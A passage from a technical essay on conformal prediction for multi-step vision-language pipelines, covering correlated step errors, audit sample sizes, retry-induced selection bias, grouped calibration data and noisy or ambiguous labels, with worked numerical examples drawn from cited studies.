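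The bound is due to Hunter (1976), and *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) lists it as one of only a few usable upper bounds of its kind. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives an example where it isn't the best possible bound for the given overlaps. For three steps, however, Li proves that no better upper bound exists without data on how often all three fail together.

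### Identical correlations, different failure rates

Knowing exactly how often each step misses, and how often each pair misses together, isn't enough to determine how often a chain of three steps fails. Li constructs two pipelines in which each step misses half the time and every pair misses together 27% of the time, so every pairwise correlation is 0.08. The table shows how many steps miss in 100 runs.

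| Steps that miss | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 runs | 4 runs |
| One | 0 | 69 |
| Two | 69 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 27 |

Both pipelines have 150 misses. In pipeline A, most of them fall in runs with exactly two misses, which leaves 27 runs with none and a failure rate of 73%. In pipeline B, many runs have a single miss and 27 runs miss at every step, and the failure rate is 96%. Independent steps would fail in 87.5% of runs, so a pipeline can fail more often than one with independent steps even when errors are positively correlated between every pair of steps.

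The example is extreme because no one would deploy steps that miss half the time. With three steps at 90% coverage and pairwise correlations of 0.298, Li's formula gives a possible failure rate of 19.0% to 22.6%, compared with 27.1% under independence. A designer could tolerate that uncertainty. The construction is more useful as a warning against reporting a precise failure rate for a long pipeline from pairwise correlations.

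### Correlation that comes from the labels

Li measured an average correlation of 0.78 between the two steps, then found that the task design caused most of it. The second step was supposed to name the attack technique, but in all 20,958 samples checked, its label was just the first step's category under another name, so getting one step right almost always meant getting the other right.

The same thing happens whenever one label determines another and the prediction sets are consistent with that relation. Suppose one step reads a bar's year and another decides whether the year is before 2020. If the first set contains the correct year, a consistent second set contains the correct answer, so the second step can miss only when the first one does. The rate at which both miss then equals the smaller of the two miss rates. With miss rates of 5% for the first step and 3% for the second, the correlation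 between misses is 0.77, even if the models have learned nothing that links their errors.

After Li replaced the second task with one that had its own labels, the average correlation fell to 0.298, but the two datasets differed widely. On CIC-IDS-2018, the correlation was close to zero for all six language models. On RT-IoT2022, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, with an average of 0.58. A correlation measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and 0.298 can serve only as an illustration for charts.

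Proof-of-Perception could be open to the same artefact, because Fayyazi and Akrami derive some step labels by working back from the known final answer. Anyone who used these labels to measure how often steps fail together might find an overlap that comes from the labelling.

### Shared difficulty or shared models

Two steps can fail together because the input is hard or because the same model performs both and brings the same weaknesses to each. Li separated the two explanations by comparing pairs of steps on the same traffic. A single model performed both steps in one condition, and two different models performed them in another, covering all 30 ordered pairs of the six models. A control shuffled the samples so that the two results no longer belonged to the same input.

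| Pairing | Correlation, RT-IoT2022 | Correlation, CIC-IDS-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Different models | 0.509 | 0.028 |
| Same model, shuffled samples | 0.006 | −0.004 |

On RT-IoT2022, changing the model barely changed the correlation, but breaking the link to the input removed it. Li concludes that some inputs are hard for every model at both steps, and detected no effect from using the same model for both.

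The evidence supports the main conclusion but doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the models themselves. On RT-IoT2022, the confidence interval for that effect reaches 0.0053, nearly 30% of the total covariance of 0.018. CIC-IDS-2018 provides little evidence because it has almost no correlation to explain. The models also learned each task from the same training data, so some of what counts as "hard for every model" may come from gaps in that data.

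### How much data an audit needs

A designer can use an overlap only after demonstrating it on labelled runs. If both steps miss together in 1.7% of runs, it takes about 180 labelled runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. If they miss together in 0.1% of runs, it takes about 3,000. Li proves that no valid method can avoid this dependence on the size of the overlap, since a pipeline with no overlap would also produce a sample without a joint miss.

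Showing that the chain meets a stricter limit than the union bound requires more runs. If the true failure rate is 8.3%, an audit needs more than 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10%. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true rate and the limit, so halving the margin quadruples it.

Li's results follow this pattern. With 397 audited runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, the average certified failure rate was 12.4%, worse than the union bound's 10%. With 3,500 and 1,376 audited runs, the average fell to 8.6%, and seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset had a rate below 10%, including all six on RT-IoT2022.

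These figures come from a direct audit, which counts the runs with at least one miss and computes an upper confidence limit for their share, without using correlations. When Li instead combined separate limits for each step's miss rate and for the overlap, the certified rate was 9.9%, so nearly all the gain disappeared. Counting failures directly is better when complete labels are available for the same runs, and the combined method is for cases where only summaries of steps or pairs are available.

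Much of the gain is also unrelated to correlation. Across the 12 combinations, the two steps' measured miss rates add up to 8.4% on average, below the 10% allowed, and 7.3% of runs contain a miss. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.7 percentage points below the budget, 1.6 because the steps missed less often than permitted and 1.1 because their misses overlapped.

An audit can show that an existing chain is safer than the union bound implies, but it doesn't make the conformal sets smaller. Using that extra safety to shrink the sets requires calibrating again.

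### The same correlation in a chain and in a cross-check

When error rates are fixed, positive correlation between errors makes a chain less likely to fail, because a chain fails if any of its steps fails, but it makes a cross-check more likely to fail completely, because that happens only if both components fail. The table shows both effects for two components with an error rate of 5% each.

| Event | Independent | Correlation 0.298 | Always fail together |
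|---|---|---|---|
| Either fails | 9.75% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5% |

The expected number of errors is the same in every column, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs, so more runs have two errors and more have none. In the middle column, the first row falls by 1.4 percentage points and the second rises by the same amount. This lowers the chain's risk by only 15% but raises the cross-check's risk almost sevenfold.

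*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes the same distinction and warns that assuming independence underestimates how often redundant paths fail together, the risk that redundancy is meant to control. For longer chains, Li proves that positive dependence helps if the failures are "associated", a stronger condition than positive correlation between every pair. The failures in Pipeline B from the earlier example are positively correlated in every pair but aren't associated.

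Correlated errors can help or hurt when a pipeline merges conformal sets. For example, two text readers might each return a set of possible year labels. If the pipeline keeps only the labels in both sets, it loses the right year when either reader misses it, and this happens less often when the readers tend to miss together. If the pipeline instead keeps every label in either set, it loses the right year only when both readers miss it, which correlation makes more likely. In that case, the user gets larger sets but less protection than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

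### Two text readers and one blurred image

Suppose a pipeline checks the smudged "2018" label by asking two text readers and accepting the label if they agree. Each reader is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one label in 400, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.298, both are wrong on one in 60. The check misses an error only when both readers return the same wrong string, which is more likely when a smudge makes an 8 look like a 9.

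Running the same model twice is a particularly weak check. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, studied a vision-language model that turns screenshots of simulated phone apps into lists of text and icons. When the model misread an element in one episode, it misread that element in another 73.2% of the time, compared with the 30.9% expected if errors at the same rate were independent. When it misread the same text twice, it wrote the same wrong text 98.9% of the time.

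Some of this repetition is expected, because the simulator draws repeated screens identically and the reader always picked its most likely output. But when Xu and Wang had the reader sample its output at random, misreadings still recurred 61.1% of the time, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. A larger model from the same family repeated its errors 77.7% of the time, more often than the smaller one.

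Using a different model is better in principle, but the gain may be small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics. Replacing a weak reader with a stronger one can therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing models' outputs.

The text-reading system in *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares several vision-language models' readings of the same image. It accepts the result if the readings are similar and otherwise sends the image to a stronger model. This works well when the models make different mistakes. If they share a mistake, however, their readings agree and the system accepts the error without using the stronger model.

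Adding more readers of the same image doesn't solve the problem either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes errors with a simple model in which a share $\pi$ of inputs defeats every reader, and on the rest each reader errs independently with probability $a$. The chance that all $m$ readers are wrong is

$$\pi + (1 - \pi)\,a^m ,$$

which never falls below $\pi$. Error rates of 5% and a correlation of 0.298 correspond to $\pi$ of about 1.5% and $a$ of about 3.5%. Two readers are then both wrong on 1.67% of labels, and a third reader reduces this only to 1.55%. Independent readers would have gone from 0.25% to 0.0125%. The pairwise correlation can't reveal this floor by itself, because other patterns of error with the same correlation have a different one.

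Different kinds of text-recognition systems may make different errors. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five vision-language models with traditional text recognisers on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. The vision-language models made errors that the traditional systems didn't, such as endless repetition and text in the wrong script. When the researchers altered characters on the page, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system did. Pairing the two kinds of system could therefore expose cases where a vision-language model replaces the displayed text with more probable text, but it would help less with a label too blurred for any system to read.

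Li's comparison suggests the same limit, since switching models barely changed the correlation on RT-IoT2022. If the difficulty lies in the image, the check needs different evidence, such as a sharper crop from the original file, a second photograph, or a sentence in the report that states the year. Proof-of-Perception's high-resolution retry helps only if the original file contains detail that the first reading lost.

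### Reading the 88.6% in Proof-of-Perception

Fayyazi and Akrami report 88.6% coverage for the answer step alone. This figure doesn't count misses at the other steps, so it isn't the joint coverage of a whole run, and it isn't evidence that composition lowers coverage by only a point or two.

An answer can still be right despite such misses, as it was when a misplaced axis shifted both bar readings equally. Answer coverage may therefore be high because the steps tend to miss on the same questions, in which case the evidence behind a correct answer is usually sound. Or the steps may miss on many different questions without making the answer wrong, in which case that evidence is often flawed.

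The published figures are consistent with joint coverage well below single-step coverage or close to it, depending on how misses are correlated. If a run has a text step, a box step, a chart step and an answer step, each with the coverage measured for its type, joint coverage lies between 60.8% and 88.6%. It would be 66.2% if misses were independent. Real programs may be longer, since the system uses 11.2 units per question on DocVQA and a tool call uses one unit. For ten steps with 91% coverage each, joint coverage lies between 10% and 91%, and would be 39% if misses were independent.

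Measuring how often every accepted set in a run contains the true output would settle this. People would label the true output of every step in a sample of runs, then report the share of runs with no misses alongside answer coverage on the same runs. The labels must not come from the final answers, for the same reason that Li's first measurement was invalid. Shuffling the misses between runs of the same program would then show how much of the result is due to correlation.

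A sample of 100 four-step runs is enough to tell joint coverage of 66% from 88.6%, because the margin of error is about 9 points. With 1,000 runs, the margin is about 3 points. If joint coverage were 66%, about a quarter of the answer sets that contain the right answer would depend on at least one step whose set missed the correct result.

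## Whether calibration data match the pipeline as it runs

Every coverage guarantee described so far assumes that calibration examples are exchangeable with the ones the pipeline meets in use. For an image classifier, this assumption usually fails only when the inputs change. A pipeline that retries steps, adds new ones and passes prediction sets from one step to the next can break it even if the questions stay the same. Proof-of-Perception's published design includes most of the ways this can happen. Fayyazi and Akrami measured coverage close to 90% for every type of step, so any loss of average coverage was small or cancelled out.

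### Retrying until the set is small

Suppose a pipeline runs 100 text steps. In 70 of them the conformal set holds a single string, which is right 60 times. In the other 30 it holds several strings, and the right one is always among them. Coverage is 90%, as calibrated. The controller accepts the 70 single strings and retries the other 30 steps until each set holds only one string. If 24 of those sets hold the right string, the total is 60 + 24 = 84 out of 100, so coverage falls to 84%.

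All ten of the original misses were in single-string sets, which the controller never retried because they look certain. It retried only sets that already contained the right string, so retrying could only lower coverage. In this example, coverage would stay at 90% even if the text reader made no errors on the retries. In practice, some larger sets also miss the right string, and a sharper crop can recover it, so retries may also raise coverage.

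Stopping at the first small set lowers coverage even if every attempt is valid on its own. Suppose each new reading is like a fresh draw from the original 100 steps. Each reading then has 90% coverage, but the controller keeps only single-string readings, which are correct in 60 of 70 cases (85.7%).

Fayyazi and Akrami's controller receives the size of each set and can retry the step, so this effect could occur in their system. They don't report coverage separately for retried steps or state whether their figures describe the first set or the last one. If the figures describe the last set, no loss close to six points occurred. Breaking the figures down by the controller's action would answer the question without new labels.

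The underlying problem is selection, which happens when someone looks at the data before deciding which predictions to rely on. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset on which more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only "active" were wrong, although the allowed miss rate was 1%. An average over all compounds hides such errors if few compounds receive that set. Selection can also make coverage too high. On HIV screening data, ordinary conformal sets for the compounds with the highest predicted activity contained the true label too often under one nonconformity score and too rarely under another.

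Jin and Ren's method gives a guarantee for the selected cases themselves:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \text{ is selected}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

The method swaps each calibration example in turn with the new input and checks whether the same selection rule would then have selected the calibration example. The examples that would have been selected form a reference set, and the usual rank rule applies only to their scores. The proof requires a selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples. Given the selection, the new input is then exchangeable with the reference set, though no longer with the whole calibration set.

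Of 1,000 calibration steps in the same proportions as before, 700 have single-string sets, and 600 of those sets contain the correct string. These 700 steps are roughly the reference set for a new single-string step. The rank rule picks the 631st smallest of their scores as the new threshold. This is higher than the original threshold, which covered only 600 of the 700, so some single-string sets gain a second string. The controller accepted the step because its set was small, but a set with 90% coverage after this selection may be larger.

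Jin and Ren tested this kind of selection on predictions of how long patients stayed in intensive care, using 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They selected patients whose preliminary interval was at most five days wide. The ordinary intervals missed these patients' true length of stay more often than allowed, and the new method widened the intervals enough to reach the target coverage.

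A retry affects which steps are selected and also produces a new reading. A designer can handle both effects by fixing the retry rule and its cut-offs on separate data, then running the calibration steps through the same rule. The designer sets separate thresholds for steps the controller accepts at once and steps it accepts after a retry. If the controller retries 5% of 8,000 calibration steps, 400 are available to set the second threshold, which is enough to be useful.

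### Capped sets and missing candidates

Proof-of-Perception keeps at most five strings and three boxes, which can only lower coverage. The repair described earlier gives an infinite score to calibration examples whose true output is missing from the shortened list. Its drawback is small if omissions are rare. For 90% coverage, if the list lacks the right string in 4 of every 100 calibration steps, the threshold must admit the right string in 90 of the other 96, or 93.75%. But the designer has to count omissions in the lists that remain after any retries, because a retry generates new candidates.

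The caps did little harm on average, but Fayyazi and Akrami concede that rare cases, such as unfamiliar fonts with extreme letter spacing, can require larger candidate sets. A cap of five prevents those larger sets in the cases that need them.

The cap also weakens the signal the controller relies on. A label with six plausible readings and a label with 600 both give a set of five, so set size no longer distinguishes a slightly blurred word from an illegible one. Passing the controller the number of candidates below the threshold before the set is shortened would fix this with almost no overhead.

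### Scores trained on the calibration examples

Fayyazi and Akrami's training objective averages the loss for the certificate heads over the calibration examples themselves. The loss penalises true outputs that score well above the threshold, so training lowers the same scores that the system then uses to compute the threshold. Training doesn't directly lower the scores of true outputs at new steps. In the extreme case, a head memorises the calibration examples and gives all their true outputs a score of zero. The threshold is then zero, and the sets may exclude nearly every true output on new inputs.

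A small network trained on thousands of steps is unlikely to go that far. But if the threshold leaves out 10% of the true outputs that the head has seen and 13% of new ones, coverage is 87% rather than 90%, and the calibration data don't show the shortfall. The threshold also goes out of date whenever the head changes, so the system must at least recompute it after the last training update.

Using separate data for training and calibration solves this problem. Cheung and colleagues split labelled traces into three disjoint groups, for training the score, choosing the threshold and testing, and they settle all preprocessing and design choices before looking at the calibration traces. If Proof-of-Perception set aside half of 8,000 independent calibration steps for training the heads, the usual margin around the target coverage would grow only from 0.7 to about 0.9 percentage points.

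### Hard examples in the calibration set

Proof-of-Perception adds hard examples to its calibration set. This raises the threshold, which tends to make the prediction sets larger and more likely to contain the correct answer. However, the 90% coverage rate no longer describes any group of inputs that a user will encounter.

Suppose the calibration set contains 9,000 ordinary steps and 1,000 hard ones, and a threshold chosen for 90% coverage excludes the true output on 1,000 of these steps. If 400 of those are hard steps and 600 are ordinary, coverage is 60% on hard steps and 93.3% on ordinary ones. Users with ordinary documents then get larger prediction sets than they need for 90% coverage, while users whose documents all resemble the hard examples get only 60% coverage. Only users with the same nine-to-one mixture get 90%.

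Fayyazi and Akrami found that removing the hard examples increased the drop in coverage on altered test images by about 2.5 points. But the search for hard examples also uses these test alterations (swapped fonts, clutter, slight warping and shuffled panels), so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of difficulty. A designer can keep most of the benefit by using hard examples only for training and lowering the allowed miss rate if the prediction sets need a safety margin.

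Hard calibration examples raise coverage, while capping the prediction sets and training the scores on the calibration examples lower it. The measured averages near 90% may therefore result from errors that offset each other. With a new text reader or a different cap, the errors could stop offsetting, whereas a valid calibration procedure would keep its coverage guarantee as long as the designer recalibrated after each change.

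### Many steps from one document

Fayyazi and Akrami report how many steps their calibration data contain, but not how many documents or images the steps come from. Text steps on the same scanned page share its font, resolution and blur, so their scores tend to be high or low together.

Coverage can fall below its target when many calibration steps come from the same page. In an extreme case, 100 calibration steps come from five pages with 20 steps each, and all steps on a page have nearly the same score, so there are in effect only five examples. With a 90% target, the rank rule picks the 91st smallest of the 100 scores, which belongs to the hardest page. A new page has a one in six chance of being harder than all five, so coverage is about 83%.

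With many pages, average coverage is close to the target, but coverage from a single calibration set varies more than it would if the steps were independent. If 8,000 steps come from 400 pages with 20 steps each, and misses on the same page have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of coverage is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large. The 8,000 steps then give about the same precision as 1,200 independent steps, and the margin of error grows from 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

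Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, point out that an observation from a new group is not exchangeable with pooled data that contain several observations from the same group. Their simplest solution is to draw one observation at random from each group. If each page is a group, drawing one step per page makes the calibration steps exchangeable with a random step from a new page, but it discards most of the data.

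Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the data but give every group the same total weight. If there are $K$ calibration pages and page $k$ has $N_k$ steps, each of its steps gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)\,N_k},$$

and the remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite score that stands for the unseen page. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$. Coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ if the pages are exchangeable with each other and so are the steps within each page. In the example with five pages, the finite scores have a total weight of only 5/6, so the threshold is infinite. At least nine pages are necessary for a 90% target, however many steps each contains.

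Lee and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with an 80% coverage target. The table gives average coverage, with average interval width in brackets. "Pooled distributions" averages the groups' score distributions without reserving weight for a new group. "Double conformal" computes a cautious threshold within each group and then another across groups.

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 | 50 calibration groups of 5 |
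|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group | 85.5% (5.42) | 81.3% (3.84) |
| One observation per group | 81.8% (4.82) | 80.5% (3.85) |
| Pooled distributions | 76.6% (4.36) | 79.5% (3.69) |
| Double conformal | 89.4% (5.75) | 96.3% (6.34) |

With 50 groups, equal weighting gave almost the same average width as using a single observation per group. But coverage varied nearly twice as much between calibration draws with a single observation, so equal weighting is better for a team that calibrates once.

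The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen step on a new page, and each page counts equally whether it has three steps or 300. It doesn't apply specifically to the last step or the step that decides the answer. Steps in a reasoning graph are ordered, and later ones are often harder, so the assumption about steps within a page holds only if the designer draws the step at random.

Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, show how to use readings that a person has already checked in the document at hand, such as the first charts in a long annual report. Adding these readings directly to the calibration data would break the symmetry, because the number of checked readings doesn't arise in the same way as the sizes of the other groups. Their method picks a random calibration group larger than the checked sample, assigns that group's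 size to the new document, and removes the group from calibration. It then uses half of the checked readings to adjust the score to the document and adds the scores of the rest to the calibration scores. Coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$.

### Steps that depend on earlier thresholds

In Proof-of-Perception, each step's input includes the prediction sets from earlier steps. For example, a looser text threshold might pass both "2018" and "2019" to the locating step, while a stricter one might pass only "2018". The locating step's scores therefore depend on the text threshold. If the locating step was calibrated on runs with correct single labels, its calibration examples don't represent the inputs it receives in use.

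A designer could calibrate one type of step at a time, each time running a fresh batch of documents through the earlier steps, which are already calibrated. This works for a fixed chain, but it fails when one logic step feeds another. Both steps share one threshold, so the designer would need to know that threshold before collecting the data to compute it.

The controller also changes which steps are run. Suppose 80% of the steps in the original programs are easy, with 92% coverage, and 20% are hard, with 82% coverage, so the average is 90%. If the controller adds one hard step for each existing one, there are 40 hard steps for every 80 easy ones, and average coverage drops to 88.7% even though no step has become less reliable. Aborting a difficult question excludes it from the average, so coverage among the answered questions may rise.

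Fayyazi and Akrami take their calibration steps from held-out data but don't say which thresholds or controller settings produced the inputs. Their results don't isolate the effect of a mismatch between the calibration data and the running pipeline. Such a mismatch could explain why coverage of final answers was 88.6%, slightly below the target, but so could the explanations discussed earlier.

### Calibrating complete runs

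One procedure handles retries, added steps and set-valued inputs together. The designer finishes training, chooses working thresholds on separate data, and freezes everything that affects a run: models, tools, controller, budget and retry limits. The frozen pipeline then answers a fresh batch of calibration questions exactly as it would in use. People label the correct output for every step in the finished runs, including steps the controller added. Each run's score is the largest nonconformity score of a correct output in its final steps, and the usual rank rule turns these scores into a final threshold.

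In use, the controller still acts on the working thresholds. The pipeline applies the final threshold only after the run ends, to produce the sets the user sees, so this threshold can't influence the run. Because every question goes through the same fixed procedure, finished runs are exchangeable if the questions are. In that case, all the reported sets contain their true outputs in at least $1-\alpha$ of runs.

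On the 100 text steps, this procedure would count the 16 misses that remain after the retries. The final threshold would then readmit enough second candidates to bring coverage back to the target, but the earlier steps would not have used those candidates. For example, a reported label set might contain "2018" and "2019" even though the pipeline located the bar using only one of them. The user would see that the label was uncertain, but the answer might reflect only one reading.

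If the controller acts on the calibrated threshold, each threshold produces different runs. A more cautious threshold might trigger a retry that loses the right string, so more caution may not lower the failure rate. The designer would have to rerun the calibration questions at each threshold on a short list and choose one with Learn Then Test, which also needs independent questions. Wang and colleagues' method for stopping a model while it reasons avoids these reruns because its score never falls as the reasoning grows. The score could fall if a controller replaced earlier results.

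Calibration data still need to be grouped by document when the pipeline is calibrated on complete runs. Document benchmarks often contain several questions about one page, so a blurry page affects the runs for all of them. The simplest solution is to use one question per document. Labelling takes more work, since 400 runs with four steps require at least 1,600 step labels, and the designer has to calibrate again after each significant update to a model or tool. A team that cares only about the final answer can run the same procedure with known answers and no step labels.

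### Wrong labels

The proofs treat calibration labels as the truth, but some of Proof-of-Perception's step labels come from a teacher model or from working backwards from the known answer. With such labels, conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the output that the same labelling process would assign to the new step. Write $z^*$ for the true output, $\tilde z$ for that label, and $\eta$ for the share of steps with a wrong label. If the set misses the truth, either it also misses the label or the label differs from the truth. By the union bound,

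$$P(z^* \notin C) \;\le\; P(\tilde z \notin C) + P(\tilde z \ne z^*) \;\le\; \alpha + \eta .$$

If coverage of the labels is 90% and 5% of the labels are wrong, the guaranteed coverage of the truth is only 85%. To guarantee 90%, the designer would have to lower the allowed miss rate for the labels to 5%. If 10% or more of the labels are wrong, no positive miss rate gives that guarantee.

Actual coverage is often better than this bound. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote for about 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, because wrong labels usually have high nonconformity scores and so raise the threshold. Suppose 5 of every 100 labels are wrong, and all 5 are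 among the 10 that the threshold leaves out. The threshold then covers 90 of the 95 correct labels, so coverage of the truth is 94.7%. In a synthetic test with 5% random errors, they measured about 94%.

The extra coverage means larger sets or more discarded output. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of their claim labels at random, the share of image descriptions that their filter left empty rose from 25% to 54%. *SCOPE* (2026) applies conformal calibration to language models that judge which of two responses is better. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the error rate among accepted judgments stayed below the 10% limit, but when 20% were flipped, many configurations accepted almost no judgments.

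Systematic errors can lower coverage. In another synthetic test, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples from the rarest class as the most common one, and coverage fell below the target. They also prove that, for any kind of label noise, at least one nonconformity score gives lower coverage with noisy labels than with clean ones. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes how coverage carries over from noisy labels to true outputs if the true outputs are at least as likely as the noisy labels to score below the chosen threshold. Random errors usually meet this condition, but errors that the labeller shares with the pipeline tend to violate it.

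Labels that a system derives from the final answer can create such shared errors. In the chart example, the parser misplaces the axis and reads 43 and 58 million instead of 40 and 55 million. The known answer is 15 million. If the system accepts 58 million for 2021 and works backwards, it labels the 2019 bar 58 − 15 = 43 million. This label matches the parser's reading, so the calibration set records an error of zero when the real error is 3 million. Labels from a teacher model that misplaces the axis in the same way would also hide the error.

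Fayyazi and Akrami don't report how many step labels are inferred or which labels they used to measure coverage. If the test labels come from the same processes, the measured step coverage partly reflects agreement with those processes. The 88.6% for final answers is easier to interpret because the benchmarks supply the answers.

Corrections exist if the designer knows how the errors arise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, a paper from 2023, develops methods that adapt to label errors and reduce the often excessive caution that random errors cause. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a simple formula for the case in which a known share $\varepsilon$ of labels has been replaced by a random class. If the sets contain a share $\hat F^n$ of the noisy labels and include on average a share $\hat F^r$ of all classes, estimated coverage of the true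 labels is

$$\frac{\hat F^n - \varepsilon\,\hat F^r}{1 - \varepsilon}.$$

If 5% of year labels are random and the sets contain two of 20 possible years on average, a threshold that covers 86% of the noisy labels covers (0.86 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.95 = 90% of the true ones. The formal guarantee includes some slack for estimation error. The formula helps little when a teacher model supplies the labels, because its mistakes tend to be plausible readings rather than random ones.

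Einbinder and colleagues also give a general correction for noise of limited size, but its sign is wrong in the preprint. As printed, it raises the allowed miss rate by roughly the size of the noise, whereas maintaining coverage of the true labels requires lowering it. They doubt that the correction is useful in practice because it depends on a distance between distributions that is difficult to estimate.

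Checking a sample of the labels directly is more practical. If people verify 400 randomly chosen labels and find 12 wrong, the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Calibrating to 95% coverage on the remaining labels would then support a guarantee of 90% coverage for the true labels, subject to the 95% confidence in that error bound. But the 400 labels, once corrected, are also a clean calibration set. If they come from separate documents, calibrating on them gives 90% coverage on average, though the coverage from a single calibration set can differ from this by about three points. For most teams, these 400 labels are probably more useful than thousands of inferred labels with unknown kinds of errors.

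### The right output after a wrong input

A label can also be ambiguous because nobody has defined what counts as right. Suppose the question is about 2019, when sales were 40 million, but the locating step passes the 2018 bar to the value step, which correctly reads it as 31 million. An annotator could mark 31 million as right, because the value step read the bar it was given correctly, or as wrong, because it isn't the 2019 figure.

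Judging each step by the input it received shows where the error began. The value step's intervals stay narrow, but their coverage applies to the 2019 bar only if the locating step was also right. Judging each step by the original question makes the later intervals wide enough to allow for earlier mistakes, as in Ramalingam and colleagues' method for programs. The interval around 31 million would have to reach 40 million. The designer then learns more about the answer but less about which step caused the error.

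Either convention can work if annotators use the same one for calibration and testing, but mixing them would break exchangeability even on identical documents. Fayyazi and Akrami refer to the true output of each step without defining it for a step whose input is wrong or is a set of several labels. Their two sources of inferred labels could follow different conventions. Working backwards from the final answer naturally gives the values that the question requires, while a teacher model that sees only the crop of the 2018 bar would give 31 million.

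Cheung and colleagues' method for certifying the opening of a reasoning trace mostly avoids the problem. An opening fails if it contains any annotated error, so only the position of the first error matters, and annotators don't have to decide what would have been right after it. They still need to agree on what counts as an error. The guarantee is relative to the annotations, whether they come from people, a program or a language model, and the designer must fix the annotation protocol before calibration.

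### When annotators disagree

People disagree about the correct label for some inputs. Three of five people might read a smudged date as "2018" and two as "2019". Recording the majority answer as the truth leaves this disagreement out of the calibration data.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested calibration on voted labels using photographs of skin conditions, about which dermatologists often disagree. Sets calibrated to contain the voted label 72% of the time fell short of that rate by about 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations. Replacing the experts' noisy opinions with a single voted label thus lowered coverage, whereas one person's random errors in the calibration set raised it.

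Their alternative preserves the experts' disagreement by turning their opinions on each calibration image into probabilities and drawing several labels from them. The smudged label would count as "2018" in about 60% of the draws and "2019" in about 40%. This closed the gap in their experiments. They also extend the method to calibration sets that contain altered copies of the original images, which is more principled than adding only the copies the system failed on.

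Several labels for one image are not exchangeable with a single label for a new image, so the usual proof no longer applies. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that Stutz and colleagues average over the sampled labels and obtain a guarantee of $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for an allowed miss rate of 10%. Lee and colleagues' theorem suggests that this guarantee is lower than it needs to be. Repeated labels are a special case of grouped data, with each image as a group. Giving each image equal weight guarantees the full 90% for one annotator's label on a new image, provided that the images are exchangeable and the annotators of each image are too. The guarantee then covers agreement with a randomly chosen annotator, which is about as close to the truth as an ambiguous label allows.

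## Whether average coverage holds for hard inputs, weak scores and new conditions

Even with clean labels and calibration runs that match the pipeline, conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average. People call a step miscalibrated when its confidence scores are poor or when its threshold was set under conditions that no longer apply. With poor scores, average coverage still holds, but the prediction sets are larger and the misses are concentrated on hard inputs. An outdated threshold causes even average coverage to fail.

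Suppose a team calibrates the value step on 800 clean charts and 200 blurred ones. The threshold is 3 million, which covers 780 of the clean charts (97.5%) and 120 of the blurred ones (60%). Overall coverage meets the 90% target, but 80 of the 100 misses are on blurred charts, which make up only a fifth of the set. This happens because the score is a plain distance, which gives every chart the same margin. Dividing the distance by a good estimate of the reader's uncertainty would fix this. If errors are normally distributed within each kind of chart, margins of 2.2 million for clean charts and 5.9 million for blurred ones cover 90% of each, and the average width hardly changes.

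If users start photographing charts with their phones and half of the charts are blurred as a result, coverage under the old threshold drops to about 79%, even though the reader is no worse on any given chart. The better score would keep coverage at 90%, but it would also fail on photographs that cause errors without raising the reader's uncertainty estimate.

### Set sizes for 18 vision-language models

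In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured how large conformal sets get when models answer multiple-choice questions about images. They tested 18 models on six datasets with a 90% coverage target, using half of each dataset for calibration. The table covers the 16 models whose answer probabilities they could read. Each option's score is one minus its probability. The last column shows the average set size that random scores would give, about 90% of the options.

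| Dataset | Options (up to) | Average set size | Range across models | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 4.5 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 6 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.0 | 5.4 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 to 4.1 | 4.5 |
| WorldMedQAV (medical images) | 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 to 4.8 | 5.4 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 6 | 4.5 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 5.4 |
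| MMMU-Pro (harder college subjects) | 10 | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.2 | 9.0 |

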